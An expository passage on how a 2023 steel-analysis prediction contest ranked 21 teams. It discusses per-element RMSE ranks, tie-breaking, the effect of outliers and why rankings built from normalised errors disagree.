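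*Quantification of alloying elements in steel targets* (Képeš, Vrábel and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which 21 teams estimated the amounts of four elements in steel. Nickel made up as much as 35% of a sample by weight and chromium 25%, but manganese only about 2% and molybdenum 3.5%. An average of the errors would have depended mostly on nickel and chromium, so the organisers ranked the teams by RMSE on each element and averaged the four ranks.

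All four errors were in the same unit, but Képeš and colleagues ask whether an error of 0.1 percentage points matters equally when a sample contains 0.2% of an element and when it contains 20%. They note that the answer depends on the application, and the contest was not designed for a particular one. A steelworks would know what each error costs and could add these costs up. Without that information, ranks were a reasonable choice.

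The rules used the size of differences only to break ties. If two teams had the same mean rank, the organisers would compare how far each was ahead of the next-best prediction. Such ties are quite likely because, with only four elements and no ties within an element, mean ranks differ in steps of 0.25 (three first places and one second place give 1.25).

The winning team was the only one in the top three on every element, although no team came first on all four. One of its closest rivals predicted nickel and chromium almost perfectly, except for one sample whose chromium it greatly overestimated. Képeš and colleagues conclude that this team missed first place because of a few outliers.

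Ranking by element offered only limited protection against those outliers. RMSE squares the errors, so one bad prediction out of 15 can give a team a very poor score on an element before the teams are ranked. Ranking then limits the effect of that score, but with 21 teams and four elements, one element can still change a team's mean rank by up to five places. Ranking by mean absolute error would have reduced the effect of the outliers within each element.

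The organisers also published unofficial rankings based on average errors, after dividing the errors on each element by those of the worst, median or best team. These rankings can disagree because they are arithmetic means of errors relative to different references. When the errors are divided by the worst team's, one very poor entry can shrink the differences between all the other teams on that element. Dividing by the best team's error magnifies differences instead, so an element that one team predicts almost perfectly can dominate the average. A geometric mean would have ranked the teams in the same order with any of the three references.
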